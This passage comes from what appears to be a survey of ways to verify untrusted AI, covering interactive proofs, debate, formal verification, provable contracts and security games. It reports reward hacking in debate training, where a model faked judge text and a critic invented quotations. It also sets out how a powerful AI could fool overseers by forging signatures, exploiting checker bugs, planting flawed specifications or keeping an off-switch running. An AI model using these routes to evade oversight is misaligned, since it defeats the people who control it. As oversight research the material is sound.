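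The prover can also avoid a conversation by computing the verifier's "random" numbers itself, as hashes of its own messages. In the sum-check example, a dishonest prover could then try false lines in private until the hash produced the lucky number, which would take about 100 attempts on average, or about 2^128 with a 128-bit prime. An adversary with unlimited computation would succeed, just as it can forge the public-key signatures in Section 3. If Gabbay's certificates from Section 2 rely on arguments of this kind, such an AI could attach a valid certificate to an action that breaks the policy.

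### Models that prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies interactive proofs to trained models. A user can learn little about a particular answer from a benchmark score of 99%. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove it correct to a fixed verifier, which humans have written and proved sound. The model may often fail to prove its answer, but the verifier will almost never accept a wrong answer from any model, even one with unlimited computation.

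They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 12 and 18 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 1, because 12 × (−1) + 18 × 1 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides the left side of the equation, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. The verifier therefore never accepts a wrong answer.

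A small language model with 6.3 million parameters gave the right answer 99.8% of the time after ordinary training, but it couldn't prove anything.

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also show intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

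Training improved only the model's ability to produce proofs. The guarantee comes from the verifier, so it would be just as strong for an untrained model. But Amit and colleagues had to train the model for one task with one verifier, and each new task needs someone to design a sound verifier.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained the verifier as well as the prover. The verifier was a small model that judged solutions to school mathematics problems. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. The verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check. However, no soundness theorem covers a learned verifier, so a stronger sneaky prover might still fool it.

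### Debate and human judgment

The verifier in sum-check needs a formula, but nobody can write one for human judgments such as whether a contract is fair to a tenant. Theorists therefore treat human judgment as a black box, or oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE does not hold in general for computations that consult an oracle. Adding a second AI that argues against the first can allow the verifier to check such computations.

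In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice, one of the AIs, claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Alice must say how many lie in each half, and claims 15 up to 50 and 11 above. The other AI, Bob, points out that the second count is wrong. Alice then has to split that half in two, and so on, until the dispute is about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and check that one number. A debate about how many primes there are up to 2^100 takes about 100 rounds.

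Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge who gets the right answer if both debaters, who may have unlimited computation, play optimally. A judge who sees only one AI's answer can decide only problems in NP. Unlike the soundness of an interactive proof, this result depends on the opponent. If one debater lies and the other misses the lie or prefers to help the liar, the judge may accept it. The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

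In their first experiment, two agents revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### An honest debater with limited computation

Optimal play in a debate might require Bob to compute for longer than the age of the universe. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues limits the honest debater to polynomial time and leaves the dishonest one unlimited. In the simplest version of its protocol, Alice writes out every step of an argument, Bob picks one step that he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

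If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step of her argument must be wrong, however clever she is, and Bob can find that step by going through the argument. If every step is right, even an unlimited Bob has no error to identify. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, and the number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. The result also covers solutions that only Alice could have found, if Bob has time to check the supporting argument. An AI of limited ability could therefore expose the false claims of an unlimited one.

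Real people disagree with each other and with themselves, so in a second theorem each judgment has a probability. The paper's example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice might exclude a study and estimate that 75% of raters would find it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who find the study flawed is close to 75%.

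This version requires that if the probability of each human judgment shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater then needs on the order of K²T log T steps, and the judge needs on the order of K² human judgments. For an argument of a million steps, the method therefore saves human effort only if K is well below 1,000. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

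Both theorems assume that one debater is honest and can predict human judgments accurately. They also use cross-examination, in which the judge questions separate copies of a debater that can't communicate. People must be able to check the full argument, given enough time. The protocol doesn't help an AI that reaches a correct answer in a way it can't break into steps people can check.

### Errors that nobody can locate

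Writing out a complete argument may take too long. Recursive debate avoids this by expanding only the disputed part, as in the prime-counting example. But it has a weakness that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument that everyone knows contains an error, but nobody can find it.

Suppose N is the product of two large secret primes and Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors up to √N into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can quickly verify that N isn't prime, so he knows that one of the ten statements is false. But he can't identify which one without locating a factor, and RSA's security depends on the assumption that this is infeasible. The hardness assumption therefore protects the liar here, but only when the honest side's computation is limited, because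 Bob could factor N if his computation were unlimited.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. Bob no longer needs to find the error and only estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The debate has these steps:

1. Alice states a claim, and Bob estimates the probability that it is true.
2. Alice predicts whether that estimate will prove too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q smaller claims.
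3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of answers to the smaller claims, which implies a new estimate for the larger one. Alice gains in proportion to the gap between the old and new estimates if the predicted direction was right, and loses if it was wrong.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor, while giving a zero chance that all ten are empty. Alice can't tell which range contains the factor either, so she will probably pick an empty one, where Bob's 90% is off by only 10 percentage points. When she splits that range into ten, Bob gives each part a 99% chance of being empty. Alice earns very little because Bob's errors are small and get smaller with each split.

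The main theorem gives a separate guarantee for each side when that side is honest. Here n is the length of the question, d is the number of levels into which Alice breaks the claim, η is a margin of error, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

| Honest side | Computation allowed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob may be unlimited. Alice must be able to answer every smaller claim. | For most questions, Alice's expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). |
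| Bob | Bob needs a circuit of about q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η² gates, each of which may call on Alice's own strategy. | Alice's average payoff is at most P(Alice is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η. |

The second guarantee depends on Bob's power relative to Alice's. It would cover an Alice with unlimited computation only if Bob could use the same unlimited computer. This puts the overseer in a much weaker position than in an interactive proof, where a laptop is enough.

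An argument has stability ρ if changing each smaller claim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works. Even if a sixth of all studies were worthless, the majority would not change, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4. A conclusion that needs all ten of its supporting claims has ρ = 10, and the debate then gives no stronger signal than picking claims at random. Many mathematical proofs are fragile in this way. The protocol can't tell true arguments of this kind from false ones, so it rejects both. The paper suggests that debaters support mathematical claims with computer-checked proofs instead, which Section 6 covers.

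The bound on Bob's circuit is enormous if taken literally. An argument of a million steps, split ten ways at each level, has d = 6. With ρ = 4, an honest Alice is guaranteed an expected payoff of only 1/16,384. If η is equally small, the bound is about 10^20 × n gates, ignoring constant factors. A trained Bob might need far fewer, but the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Nobody could carry out its construction, because it needs the true answers at every step. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper appeared in July 2026.

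### One prover and spot checks

Debate needs two AIs of similar ability, at least one of them truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) think this may be unrealistic and return to a single prover. They cite a proof that no single-prover method can work for every computation that relies on human judgment. For example, if the conclusion depends on each of 10,000 judgments, the verifier has to check them all.

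The solution is to require robust conclusions. If the result would stay the same even with 100 of the 10,000 judgments wrong, a dishonest prover must misreport more than 100 to change it. A verifier that checked 500 at random would then catch at least one false judgment more than 99% of the time. It is harder to confirm that the prover asked the right questions, since later questions may depend on earlier answers. The prover therefore sends short checksums of its questions and answers at the start, which limits how far it can change them later.

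Chen and colleagues give versions with both kinds of soundness. Against an unlimited prover, the number of human judgments needed grows with d/ε, where ε is the share of wrong judgments the conclusion can tolerate and d is now the number of layers of judgments that depend on earlier ones. If the prover runs in polynomial time and certain cryptographic assumptions hold, the number grows only with 1/ε, and a constant number of rounds is enough. An unlimited AI would break the hardness assumption that makes this saving in human effort possible.

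### Training with a weaker judge

In early tests, short debates about stories did not help the people judging them. In later experiments, debate helped when skilled humans argued but not when GPT-4 did. In 2026, researchers trained strong models to debate and measured whether they learned to solve problems or to fool the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers and stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, the trained model played Alice, who wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticized the solution and earned whatever share of the judge's votes Alice lost. The researchers used the correct answers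 only to measure the results.

In the baseline, Alice learned to insert text that falsely appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained about as reliable as before. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline. Training with the correct answers as the reward reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result.

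Debate worked only after the team restrained Bob, the critic. Without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the team weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution and the judge believed them. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the ordinary judge.

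In another test, Bob learned slowly when the researchers rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether or not that favored Alice. When they rewarded Bob only for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so accurately. Bob could recognize the truth but had trouble getting the judge to accept it, a difficulty the theorems assume does not arise. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models, critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

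Without any training, debate's success depends heavily on which models take part. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that debate helped on code, logic and mathematics when the judge was above a certain level of ability. It worked, for example, when Claude Opus 4.6 debated with Opus 4.5 as the judge. Some weaker judges summarized the critic's reasoning instead of engaging with it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but all four became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

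### When the judge makes mistakes

The verifier in sum-check does simple arithmetic, which a computer can do almost perfectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. People make mistakes when they check, and debate can make those mistakes more serious by reducing a long dispute to one small question.

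Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of possible steps. This would rarely matter if the disputed step came up at random. But a dishonest debater with complete knowledge of the judge would know which steps those are and build its false argument so that the only error fell on one of them. Bob could point to the right step and still lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) left open whether debate can work when the judge answers some questions wrongly. Their theorem does cover random disagreement among raters, which is a much milder problem.

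*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference between human and AI judges stated in its title, cites a proof that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and tests panels of several judges as a possible remedy. A panel helps if its members make different mistakes. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so an argument that deceives one may well deceive the rest.

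## Machine-checked proofs and provable contracts

At the end of a debate, a human judge checks one small step and may get it wrong. When people can state a claim in a formal language, a short program can check every step of its proof instead. Tegmark and Omohundro propose controlling powerful AI this way in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. A machine that acts only on proposals with a valid proof of safety could therefore accept them from an AI that nobody trusts.

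The premise is correct, and it covers an AI with unlimited computation. The difficulty lies in proving useful facts about real machines.

### The components of the proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro define five terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | Hardware, software, a social institution or a combination that provably meets a formal specification | A verified operating system and the computer that runs it |
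| Provably compliant hardware | Hardware that provably meets a formal specification | A lock that opens only for the correct key |
| Proof-carrying code | Software that supplies, on demand, a proof that it meets its specification | A program with a proof that it never reads another program's memory |
| Provable contract | Secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it | A drone that takes off only with a proof that its flight is safe |
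| Provable meta-contract | Secure hardware that controls how people create and change other contracts | A voting procedure for new drone rules |

Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would not run without a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past all four.

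George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for simple properties, such as type safety, which prevents a program from treating one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro think AI can extend it to much harder properties. Humans, with help from AI, would write the specification. The AI would then write the code and the proof, but never the program that checks the proof.

They expect a second AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy case in which an automated tool examined a network that had learned to add and wrote a Python program that did the same. The researchers then proved in Dafny, a verification language, that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. Addition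 is far simpler than what a language model does.

### How a small program checks a long proof

A formal proof is a list of statements. Each one must be an axiom or follow from earlier statements by a fixed rule. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, write S(x) for the number after x and use two rules for addition, x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y):

1. 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1), by the second rule.
2. 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0), by the second rule.
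3. 2 + 0 = 2, by the first rule.
4. 2 + 2 = S(S(2)), by substitution, and S(S(2)) is 4.

A checker compares the symbols in each line with the rules and needs no information about the proof's author. If someone changed the third line to 2 + 0 = 3, no rule would match, and the checker would reject the proof.

The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one takes time roughly proportional to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language that can express all of mainstream mathematics.

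The method uses no secret and no hardness assumption. It also removes the tiny chance, present in an interactive proof, that the prover gets a false claim accepted. However, the checking program has to read the whole proof, which can be enormous. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean over 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof took 129 pages. No person has to read the 13 million lines to trust the result, but someone has to read the statement of the theorem, which is about a line long, and the definitions it uses.

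Proofs about software need longer statements. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) presents Lean proofs about the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and other agents wrote the proofs without human guidance. The team accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, confirmed that it proved the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, containing the specifications and a formal description of how the processor executes each instruction.

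One of the proved properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The kernel can verify that the formal version of this property follows from the definitions, but not that the formula matches what Signal's users mean by secrecy or that real processors behave as described. It also can't prove the hardness assumption behind Signal's public-key handshake, although it can check the reduction.

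### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that nobody can overspend from a digital wallet and writes the specification as

balance − payment ≥ 0

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If the programmer declares both amounts as natural numbers, the formula is true for every payment, however large. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of it, but the wallet might still let people overspend. An AI that helped write the specification could introduce such an error deliberately.

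Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a milder version of the problem. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model translate a software package into Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only the formal model and specification. They think that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the models and specifications becomes the bottleneck.

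The checker can also have bugs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because a small, verified checker will reject any invalid proof. This argument is convincing for honest mistakes, which are unlikely to trigger a rare bug by chance. An adversary with complete knowledge would know about the bug, and if the bug let it prove 0 = 1, it could prove anything. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind and increasingly run them through a separate validation tool. Several independently written checkers would give more protection, because the AI would need a flaw in each.

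### From seL4 to 123 libraries

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, about 435 lines of code per person-year, verifying 10 million lines, which is fewer than Linux contains, would take about 23,000 person-years.

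On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project as a way to make verification practical for ordinary software. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, and the work took a few weeks.

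The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each test enters a library at a particular point, and Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), one theorem shows that the compiled test program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no amount of testing could cover them all.

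The theorem applies to a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a formal model of Linux. It doesn't cover parts of the library that the test never reaches, or the machine code the library compiles to on other kinds of processor. It also doesn't cover wrong answers. A signature checker that accepted every signature would never crash, so it could meet this specification while letting an AI replace its own rules.

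The seL4 proof covers much more of its program's behavior, because it shows that the code does what a detailed specification describes. The costs of the two projects therefore can't be compared fairly, although cost has clearly fallen a great deal. Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified", and notes that seL4 had bugs despite its proof. He does see an advantage in proofs about compiled code, which remove the need to trust the compiler. But people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux.

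### Undecidability and systems built for proof

Omohundro says that people often cite the halting problem as a reason nobody can verify software in general. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about D.

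Rice's theorem extends this to every property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as never sending a forbidden command. No test can therefore correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle's rulebook theorem in Section 2 is a result of the same kind.

But an engineer who designs a system can choose one that is easy to analyze. A loop that repeats exactly ten times will finish if each repetition does. Engineers can even prove properties of a system with an unpredictable component. For example, they can verify the rule module in Section 2 without analyzing the AI.

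Proof-carrying code avoids the theorem in another way. Its checker, like the rule module, may reject safe programs, so it only has to recognize valid proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. From this and the fact that computers have a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find. This is right in principle, because one could prove any true property of a finite machine by checking all its states. But 256 bits of memory already have 2^256 states, so a proof may be far too long to write down, and a system may be safe even if nobody can find a proof.

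### World models and guaranteed safe AI

A drone can fall on someone even if its software meets its specification. To cover such harms, a proof also needs a description of the drone's surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), which Omohundro co-wrote, proposes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the AI affects its environment, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

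The world model can be incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to overapproximate where feasible, which means allowing for more possibilities than will actually occur. Suppose a car travels at 10 meters per second and its brakes slow it by between 3 and 8 meters per second every second. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so it is at most 100/6, or about 17 meters. A verifier can then prove, without knowing the exact condition of the road, that the car never hits a wall if it always brakes at least 17 meters away.

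On ice, the deceleration might be only 1, and the car would need 50 meters. The proof would still be valid, but the car would hit the wall. If ε is the bound that the verifier proves within the model, the real guarantee is

P(violation) ≤ ε + P(the real situation lies outside the model)

Engineers can sometimes estimate the second term from experience. That is much harder with a hostile AI, which could steer toward the ice.

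### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, thinks the second term will dominate for the threats that matter most. For example, engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

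Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection and estimates that the project would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

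Even a perfect model would need data about its starting point. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 zettabytes, or over a billion one-terabyte disks.

Dickson expected AI to get better at writing proofs but not to transform modeling or measurement until it was superintelligent, when it would be too late. The proofs of 2026 are consistent with this, since they concern mathematics and computer programs, for which people could already write exact models.

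One commenter objected that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the proposals make. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification lists the forbidden sequences, the proof only has to show that the machine correctly checks each order against the list, which requires no model of the human body. But a newly designed pathogen wouldn't be on the list.

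### Omohundro's replies

In comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro agreed with most of his specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that physicists have a complete formal theory of everyday events. It holds for energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. Engineers have reliable models for their own fields, and some scientists are translating their models into Lean. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised", which Omohundro's argument partly answers.

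But people can know the basic laws and still be unable to calculate with them. Another commenter doubted that anyone given only the fundamental theory could predict how water freezes under pressure. In practice, engineers use separate approximations for each problem, choose them partly by experiment, and add large safety margins to cover what the approximations leave out. A proof based on such an approximation is only as reliable as the experiments that support it.

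A third commenter accepted that a program could carry a proof of its own correct behavior, but doubted that it could carry one that it harms nothing else. Suppose a program sends a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. A specification that ruled this out would have to describe every other system the program might reach, including bugs nobody has found.

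Omohundro answered with the narrower goal of protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. Software should have no security holes, and hardware should not leak cryptographic keys. This is much closer to what provers can now do. It would not stop an AI that built its own hardware in a hidden place, a problem he called "potentially huge". His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that infrastructure exists the most dangerous.

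### What rests on logic, keys and hardware

In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro describes a provable contract as a gatekeeper between an AI and the equipment it wants to use. The AI proposes an action with a proof that it obeys the contract, and the gatekeeper carries out the action only if the proof is valid. People write the contracts but don't approve individual actions, because they would be too slow and the AI could bribe, blackmail or manipulate them. Omohundro writes that this can produce trusted results from untrusted AI on untrusted hardware, but that any hardware checking or using those results must still be secure.

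Only part of such a system has the absolute protection of mathematical proof.

| Mechanism | What unlimited computation would allow | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a complete proof | Nothing | A correct checker and the right specification |
| Checking a compressed proof | Valid certificates for false claims | The same |
| Accepting signed orders | Forged orders | Secret signing keys |
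| Comparing a password with a random stored secret | Nothing beyond guessing | Secrecy and a limit on guesses |
| Erasing keys after tampering | Nothing | Sensors that detect every attack |

The second row matters because Omohundro suggests compressing long proofs into short certificates with the systems that blockchains use. These certificates are generally sound only against provers with limited computation (Section 5).

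Signatures cause a similar problem for provable impossibility. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But if the credential is a public-key signature, the most anyone can prove is that forging it is infeasible, given a hardness assumption (Section 3). The same applies to their proposed off switch, a chip that runs only while it receives a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. If the tokens are public-key signatures, an AI that could forge them could keep the chip running.

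The last row depends on physics. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips to erase their keys when sensors detect tampering, although an attacker could then disable a chip by setting off the sensors. They leave it to future research to prove that such a device detects every physically possible attack.

Programmers usually assume a model in which reading memory doesn't change it, but ordinary memory chips can violate this model. In a Row Hammer attack, a program reads certain memory locations in a pattern that flips bits elsewhere. Omohundro proposes adding the dangerous patterns to the model and requiring a proof that a program never uses them. This works for patterns that people have discovered, but an AI with complete knowledge would also know the patterns that people haven't discovered.

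A buyer would also have to confirm that a device matches its proof. Dickson asks how anyone could know that a machine is the one the proof describes, with the same wiring, no defects and no back door. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that adds a tiny capacitor to a chip's design. A rare instruction charges the capacitor a little each time it runs, and eventually the charge opens a back door. They propose secure factories, records of each chip's history and designs that are easier to inspect. Someone who uses an AI over the internet can't inspect the machine, and would have to rely on a signed statement from the hardware about which program it is running. That again requires the hardness assumption and trust in the chip's manufacturer.

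## Security games written for AI agents

The provable contracts in Section 6 need a formal specification, and nobody can write one for an assistant that answers any question or an agent that handles a person's email. In March 2026, Villa and colleagues wrote security games like those in Section 1 and left the specification blank. They compare AI security today with cryptography before it relied on proof.

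### A completeness game and a security game

Villa and colleagues treat chatbots, classifiers and agents as one kind of system with two phases. In the learning phase, the system turns data into a model over several rounds. In the inference phase, it takes a prompt and a context and returns a result. The prompt is the user's request, and the context is everything supplied with it, such as the developer's instructions or the text of a web page. When the system is an agent, the result is a program. If a user asks for a summary of unread emails, the program fetches the emails and calls the model again to summarize them.

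The predicate φ is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless for that prompt and context. Both games consist of training a model, running it once and evaluating φ.

| | Completeness game | Security game |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input | Any efficient algorithm that has not seen the model | The adversary |
| Extra powers | None | Any agreed combination of altering the training data, seeing the model, querying it and choosing the context |
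| What counts as a win | An acceptable result | An unacceptable result, unless the win is trivial |

A system is p-complete if every algorithm in the first game gets an acceptable result with probability at least p. A win in the second game is trivial if, for example, the adversary trains the model on the claim that elephants can fly and then asks whether they can. The adversary's advantage is

P(adversary wins) − (1 − p)

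If an assistant is 98% complete and an adversary gets an unacceptable result 5% of the time, the advantage is 3 percentage points. The system is ε-secure if no efficient adversary has an advantage above ε.

This advantage means little without p, because a model that never gives an acceptable result has p = 0, so no adversary can have a positive advantage and the model counts as perfectly secure. The completeness game also covers hostile inputs, because any efficient algorithm can choose them. An attacker who can choose the prompt and context, but can't see or query the model, has no more power than such an algorithm, so the attacker's advantage is at most zero and a successful attack shows up as a lower p. A benchmark of ordinary requests can't measure p, because p depends on the worst inputs an efficient algorithm can find.

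Nobody can run either game exactly. In the signature game, the challenger decides who won by running the verification procedure, but Villa and colleagues state that φ is "not implementable", because what counts as useful or harmless depends on the application and on the views of users, developers and regulators.

### What the theorems reduce to

The first theorem concerns the privacy of training data. A classifier learns from n labeled pictures to tell cats from dogs. An adversary supplies all but one of the training examples and two versions of the last one, and a coin toss decides which version to include. The adversary examines the model and guesses which version was included. Suppose no adversary can guess correctly with probability greater than 1/2 + ε.

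The proof swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" one picture at a time. Each swap changes the probability of any given answer by at most 2ε, so all n swaps change it by at most 2nε. But a good classifier trained on the swapped labels must give the opposite answers. If the learning method treats the two labels alike, its probability of being right is therefore at most 1/2 + nε.

With 1,000 pictures and an ε of one in a million, the classifier is right at most 50.1% of the time. With a million pictures and the same ε, the limit exceeds 100%, so it doesn't restrict the classifier's accuracy. Villa and colleagues conclude that this kind of confidentiality conflicts with usefulness, but their theorem, which they prove without a hardness assumption, establishes the conflict only when ε is much smaller than 1/n.

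The second theorem concerns a system that combines two models. A "creative" model proposes a result, and a "boring" model accepts or rejects it. For example, the creative model might produce helpful answers and the boring one might check that they are harmless. The system returns the proposal if the boring model accepts it and an empty answer otherwise. According to the theorem, if each model is complete and secure for its own criterion, the combined system is complete and secure for both.

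The proof is a reduction. It takes any adversary against the combined system and builds one adversary against each model, simulating the other model where necessary. Whenever the original adversary wins, at least one model has failed at its own task, so

P(adversary wins) ≤ P(creative model fails) + P(boring model fails)

If both models are 99% complete and 0.01-secure, each fails under attack at most 2% of the time, and the combined system at most 4%.

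The proof sketch omits a case. Suppose the creative model writes a helpful but harmful answer, and the boring model correctly rejects it. Neither model has failed, but the user gets an empty answer, which isn't helpful. The theorem therefore holds only if empty answers count as acceptable, and under that rule a system that refuses every request is perfectly complete and secure.

Cryptographic reductions usually base security on a hard problem, but this one relies on two other AI models being hard to attack, and no theorem shows that either is. The security games limit the adversary to polynomial time, but the reduction doesn't use that limit. It would therefore also hold against an AI with unlimited computation if both models could withstand such an AI.

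Hardness assumptions can also favor the model being overseen. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses them to prove that filters weaker than a model cannot, in general, catch every harmful request.

### The missing assumption

A provable defense needs a security assumption. In cryptography, this is the hardness of a mathematical problem. In an operating system, it is a trusted computing base, the part of the system that attackers cannot tamper with. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues write in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (December 2025) that for AI agents it is "unclear what the security assumption could be".

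A trained model is a poor choice for guarding a system, because if it refuses forbidden actions 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defenses on such a model. They also want defenses to withstand attackers with unlimited computation, which public-key cryptography cannot do.

*MAGIC* (2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, and proves that every response from the defender is safe if training has reached an equilibrium, in which neither model can do better by changing its strategy. The proof relies on this condition as a cryptographic proof relies on a hardness assumption, but the condition is much harder to test. Anyone can try to factor large numbers, and decades of failed attempts support every system that relies on factoring being hard. An equilibrium is a property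 of one pair of models, and confirming it would require showing that no better attack exists.

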